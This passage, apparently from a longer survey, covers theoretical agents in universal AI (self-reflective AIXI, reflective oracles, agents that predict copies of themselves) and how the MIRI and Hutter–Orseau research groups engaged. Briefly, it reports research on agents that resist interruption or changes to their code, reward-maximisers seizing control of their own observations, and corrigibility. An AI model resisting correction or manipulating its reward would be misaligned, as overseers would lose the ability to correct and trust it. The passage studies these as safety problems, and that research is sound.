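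Kusum's bound depends on the length of the rule. If the rule and a fixed constant together take 100 bits, then on average the forecasts will miss the correct probability by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,470 steps, however long the sequence runs. The theorem also covers rules that involve chance, a case that remains open for the ordinary predictor. So an agent that predicts with a reflective oracle can learn how a computable world responds to its actions, even if an uncomputable process chooses them. It learns this only for the actions that occur and may be wrong about the others.

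### An agent that expects to lose control

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combined joint prediction with a reflective oracle. His agent, self-reflective AIXI, chooses its present action by the rule

aₜ = argmaxₐ E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | ha]

where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γₜ is its weight. The expectation covers the agent's later actions as well as its observations. Unlike AIXI, this agent chooses only its present action and predicts the rest.

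The agent can therefore foresee that it may not act as it intends. Wyeth uses Samuel Alexander's example of a robot that cleans a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer. Suppose cleaning a room is worth 1, but there is a 40% chance that radiation will make the robot do something worth −2. Because AIXI plans to behave properly once inside, it values entering at 1 and keeps going back. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its record that it often misbehaves in such rooms. It then values entering at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and stays out.

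It can also correctly value the damaging lever from the first section if it gives enough weight to universes in which the lever changes its later actions.

An agent that predicts its own actions may miss good plans because it doubts its later choices. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that can stay on an island or jump into the water and swim to a better one. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the better island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. The agent swims well, but it thinks there is only a 40% chance that it would choose to swim once it was in the water. Jumping is then worth 0.4, so the agent stays and never discovers that it would have swum. AIXI jumps because it takes its own later choices for granted, but for the same reason it can't allow for corrupted actions.

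Wyeth proposed a theorem to limit this problem. If the agent is sufficiently confident that its universe consists of the true environment and an agent following its own decision rule, it should act almost optimally. But he later added a note that the proof is broken and the theorem is probably false as stated, because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take.

This can happen in the island example. Suppose the agent's rule is to stay, and the agent is 99% sure that it follows this rule. It never jumps in the universes where it follows the rule, so it has to estimate the value of jumping from the remaining 1%, in which it may well drown. It therefore stays, as predicted, and its confidence in itself doesn't correct the mistake. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen, "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem.

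He also showed that, with a reflective oracle, joint beliefs and separate beliefs about policy and environment agree up to a constant factor. Given enough evidence, an agent that starts as a dualist can learn that it is embedded, and an agent with joint beliefs can learn that it is not embedded. The choice between joint and separate beliefs matters most when the agent has little time to learn, as in a single game against a copy of itself.

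### Universes that contain copies

A team at Google, led by Alexander Meulemans and including Hutter, developed joint prediction at much greater length in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). They were interested in groups of learning agents, where each agent has to predict others that are predicting it.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favoring simple universes leads an agent to expect other agents like itself. Suppose two agents each need a 1,000-bit program. If they are unrelated, describing both takes about 2,000 bits. If the second is a copy of the first, 1,000 bits and a short copy instruction are enough. With a 20-bit instruction, the prior makes the universe with copies 2^980 times as probable as the one with unrelated agents. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

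These agents use evidential decision theory, partly because it allows them to cooperate with similar agents. It also fits current AI models, which estimate what usually follows an action and can't easily separate this from what the action causes. If the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, their predictions become accurate and they approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how much the others resemble it. In such an equilibrium, two copies of an agent can cooperate in a game whose only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

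These results require universes that contain the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles provide such universes. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult it.

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 overview, credits this framework with addressing both AIXI's lack of embeddedness and its inability to consider other AIXI agents. The overview is right about the second problem, but embeddedness also includes what the environment can do to the agent. The team's ideal agent predicts its own actions to update its beliefs, but ignores that prediction when it plans. It searches over all policies as if it would carry out whichever one it chose, so it would make the same mistake as AIXI in the radioactive room. The team also describes agents that plan *k* steps ahead and rely on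 self-prediction after that. These could in principle foresee a later loss of control, but they may also distrust themselves as the swimmer does.

### What the environment can do to each agent

| Agent | Can it consider worlds that contain its equal? | Does it allow for changes to its later actions? | How could it come to an end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | No | No, it plans them all itself | The sequence stops |
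| Reflective AIXI | Yes | No, other agents can only predict it | Only in a state with no way out |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes | Yes | In a state with no way out, or by losing control of its actions for good |
| The Google team's ideal agent | Yes | No, it plans them all itself | In the basic model, only in a state with no way out |
| The Google team's *k*-step agent | Yes | Yes, after the first *k* steps | The same, or by losing control of its later actions for good |

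A lasting loss of control is the closest any of these agents comes to death in Orseau and Ring's sense. If something replaced the agent's program, the history would contain different actions from then on, and an agent that predicts its own actions could anticipate this and try to avoid it. But the history contains only actions and observations, not the agent's code or memory, so the agent can't represent a change to either until the change affects what it does. Wyeth leaves open what would happen if his agent read its own source code and became nearly certain of its future choices. The calculation would still work, since the agent never gives any finite history zero probability, but the values it calculated for actions it was nearly certain not to take might be unreliable.

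All five agents also have unlimited computing power. Wyeth chose this to separate the problem of damage from the problem of limited computation. He no longer believes the theory of AIXI can address limited computation directly. An agent with AIXI's resources would never need a calculator or a scratchpad, so the theory can't explain when to use one. He acknowledges the risk of building a "theory of nothing", since any agent inside a universe with limited computation must be limited too.

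## How far the two groups engaged each other, and why not further

Researchers from the two groups talked, commented on each other's drafts and wrote papers together, but Orseau and Ring's measure was rarely the subject. Reflective AIXI began at MIRI, and Hutter and his collaborators have since developed it further. MIRI's main publications on embedded agents can give the impression that the groups ignored each other, because its research agenda doesn't mention the measure and *Embedded Agency* discusses it in two sentences.

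### Contact from 2011 to 2019

Both groups published at the AGI conferences. The 2011 proceedings open with Orseau and Ring's prize-winning papers and include a paper on human values by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. That year, a post on LessWrong, where MIRI's researchers discussed much of their work, announced the prize and linked to both winning papers. One reader replied that Orseau's blog post summarised them well. The 2012 proceedings contain *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* and a paper on logic and probability by Abram Demski, who later co-wrote *Embedded Agency*.

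MIRI published its interview with Orseau on 6 September 2013. Muehlhauser began with the delusion box, then asked about dualism, about AIXI as a route to general AI, and about alternatives such as the Gödel machine. Neither mentioned MIRI's own research, although that same year Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, which also affects the Gödel machine.

Orseau had other objections to the Gödel machine. He thought nobody had formalised it well enough to say whether it worked, and that searching for proofs would make it extremely slow. He compared it with Levin search, which runs candidate programs until one produces the desired output. The Gödel machine also has to search for a proof about each candidate. Orseau roughly estimated that this proof search increases the number of steps from exponential to double-exponential. For a problem of size 5, that could mean about 4 billion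 steps instead of 32.

In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares built directly on Orseau and Ring's model in their paper on agents that must trust their successors. MIRI released it as a working paper and reported in May that the AGI conference had accepted it. The conference took place in Quebec City in August. Orseau edited the proceedings with Ben Goertzel and Javier Snaider, so he probably knew the paper, though this doesn't mean that he influenced it. On 22 January 2015, MIRI released Soares's report on world-models, which contains the footnote criticising the measure.

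Contact increased in 2016. Hutter's group at the Australian National University wrote its paper on self-modification after a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that local groups ran with MIRI's support. In the paper, Everitt and colleagues thank Orseau and Jan Leike for comments on drafts.

Orseau, who had by then moved to Google DeepMind, wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate who also worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper shows how to stop a learning agent from learning to prevent or seek interruptions by its operators. It was a step towards solving a problem related to one Ring and Orseau had raised in 2011, when they argued that an agent with faked rewards would resist changes to its code.

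MIRI welcomed the paper as a new approach to corrigibility, its term for an agent's willingness to let people correct or replace it. In an earlier paper on corrigibility, Armstrong, Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had looked for agents that are indifferent to people changing their goals, whereas the new paper concerned people intervening in agents' behaviour. MIRI listed *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* and the 2013 interview as further reading. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2016) also mentioned the self-modification paper and the group's forthcoming papers on death and wireheading.

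Leike, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at the Australian National University, was the closest link between the groups. In 2016, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence published two of his papers. One, with Orseau, Hutter and Tor Lattimore, was on agents that explore by Thompson sampling. The other was the paper on the grain of truth problem, with MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein. The conference also accepted *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

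### What each group cited

The table covers four MIRI publications and two from Hutter's group.

| Publication | Work by Orseau and Ring that it cites | Other work it cites from across the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Soares's paper on successors (2014) | *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* | The interview with Orseau, and work by Hutter and Legg |
| Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda (2014) | None | Work by Hutter and Legg |
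| Soares's report on world-models (2015) | *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, in a footnote | Work by Hutter and Legg |
| Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) | *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* | Work by Hutter and Leike, and a 2017 paper on corrupted rewards that Orseau co-wrote |
| Everitt and colleagues on self-modification (2016) | Both 2011 papers and *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* | MIRI's papers on corrigibility and on learning values |
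| Martin and colleagues on death (2016) | None | MIRI's paper on corrigibility |

The most surprising omission is in the research agenda, where Soares and Fallenstein give Legg and Hutter's measure as a preliminary answer to the question of how to score an agent in the real world but don't mention Orseau and Ring's extension of it. They can't have overlooked the extension, since their own paper has "space-time embedded intelligence" in its title. The agenda cites that paper only for its results on trusting successors, and Orseau's name appears in the reference list only because he edited the proceedings that contain it. Readers would find the extension only in the footnote in Soares's report, which the agenda cites for its discussion of naturalized induction.

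None of the four MIRI publications cites the 2011 papers, which were closer to MIRI's concerns about safety than the measure was. Both the agenda and Soares's report warn that a capable reward-maximiser will take control of its own observations, but they refer to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for this danger instead of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. MIRI knew about the delusion box, since Muehlhauser's first question was about it.

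Hutter's group left out closely related work too. Everitt and colleagues credit MIRI with two of the problems they list for agents that protect their goals: such an agent may resist correction, and it may stop learning its values. But they cite neither Fallenstein and Soares's paper nor Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's on the Löbian obstacle, although both are about approving a successor. This may be because the agents Everitt and colleagues describe can calculate the value of every option exactly and don't need proofs.

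Martin and colleagues write about the death of universal agents, but they cite MIRI and not Orseau and Ring. They define death as the end of the agent's observations, a definition that doesn't depend on changes to the agent's code. Researchers in universal AI sometimes left out Orseau and Ring too, so a missing citation to them is weak evidence of a divide between the groups.

Some of Orseau's influence is also hard to see in a reference list. *Embedded Agency* mentions that a version of AIXI with Thompson sampling eventually performs optimally in computable environments, but Demski and Garrabrant refer readers to Leike's dissertation rather than the paper Orseau co-wrote on this result. In the web version, *Embedded World-Models*, however, MIRI credits *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* to Orseau and leaves out his co-author, Ring.

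### Possible explanations

MIRI's researchers published their objections to the measure. The idea that these objections limited contact between the two groups is an inference, and so are explanations based on jobs, venues or publication policy.

The best-supported explanation is that the groups were asking different questions. Orseau and Ring ranked programs from outside the world, while MIRI wanted to know how an agent inside it should reason. MIRI's use of the model also fits this explanation. Fallenstein and Soares adopted it to study an agent that must choose a successor, which is much like a programmer choosing a program. MIRI stopped using the model when it turned to how an agent learns about its world.

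Demski and Garrabrant compare their research to science and most other work on AI alignment to engineering. They treat embedded agency as an intellectual puzzle, which a measure that only ranks programs would do little to solve.

The groups' practical aims differed but partly overlapped. Soares and Fallenstein restricted their agenda to neglected problems and to tools that would specifically help people build safe systems. They worried that powerful AI might arrive before those tools did. Orseau wanted a practical theory of general AI, and told Muehlhauser that approximating AIXI was a very plausible way to achieve it. But Ring describes his work with Orseau as being about safety, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that some people see decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI research.

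Soares's criticism of the measure gave MIRI a reason not to develop it. The criticism was published after the agenda, but the agenda already refers to his report, so he had probably reached this view by then. The criticism concerned only naturalized induction, one of many problems. MIRI still recommended Orseau and Ring's paper to its readers in June 2016, more than a year later, so it hadn't dismissed their work.

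Both groups published at the AGI conferences in 2011, 2012, 2014 and 2016, so separate venues explain little of why they did not engage further. They differed more in their use of informal online writing. About 25 of the roughly 60 references in *Embedded Agency* are to blog posts, forum posts and similar web pages, while Everitt and colleagues cite none. A researcher who read only journals and proceedings would have missed much of MIRI's thinking.

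Standards of proof don't separate the groups clearly either. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he preferred simple, general approaches with a proof of convergence or of some other important property, but his final paper with Ring contains no such proof. MIRI's work on successors relied heavily on formal logic, but MIRI said in comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's website that the systems it had in mind needn't resemble theorem-provers any more than people do. It also pointed out that some of the work on successors had passed peer review and been part of an AGI conference.

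Orseau's move to Google DeepMind didn't reduce contact, since his paper with Armstrong came afterwards. His new subjects, interruption and corrupted rewards, were closer to MIRI's safety interests than the measure had been. The move may help explain why the measure received so little further work. Orseau had turned to other problems, and Ring went on to co-found a company. MIRI's priorities were changing too, and its June 2016 newsletter mentions a new research programme oriented towards machine learning.

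MIRI's 2018 decision to publish less of its research may have reduced later contact, but it can't explain the omissions in the agenda or the footnote, which came several years earlier. MIRI's main discussion of the subject, *Embedded Agency*, appeared as a paper after the decision, so the policy didn't keep it private.

### Work since 2025

The two groups' research has come closer since 2025, mostly through reflective oracles, which began as MIRI's tool and are now a standard part of universal AI. Wyeth and Hutter assess Orseau and Ring's framework and reflective AIXI in the same paper, and prefer reflective AIXI. Taylor and Leike, who had worked together on the grain of truth problem in 2016, returned to it in 2025 with Wyeth and Hutter. The Google team that includes Hutter also uses reflective oracles.

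Neither group has revived the measure in a similar way. Wyeth and Hutter consider it too general. Lewandowski and colleagues took up the idea of an agent computed by its environment, but they work on continual learning, which was Ring's original field. On MIRI's side, the 2025 theorem by Demski and colleagues excludes cases like the Simpleton Gambit.
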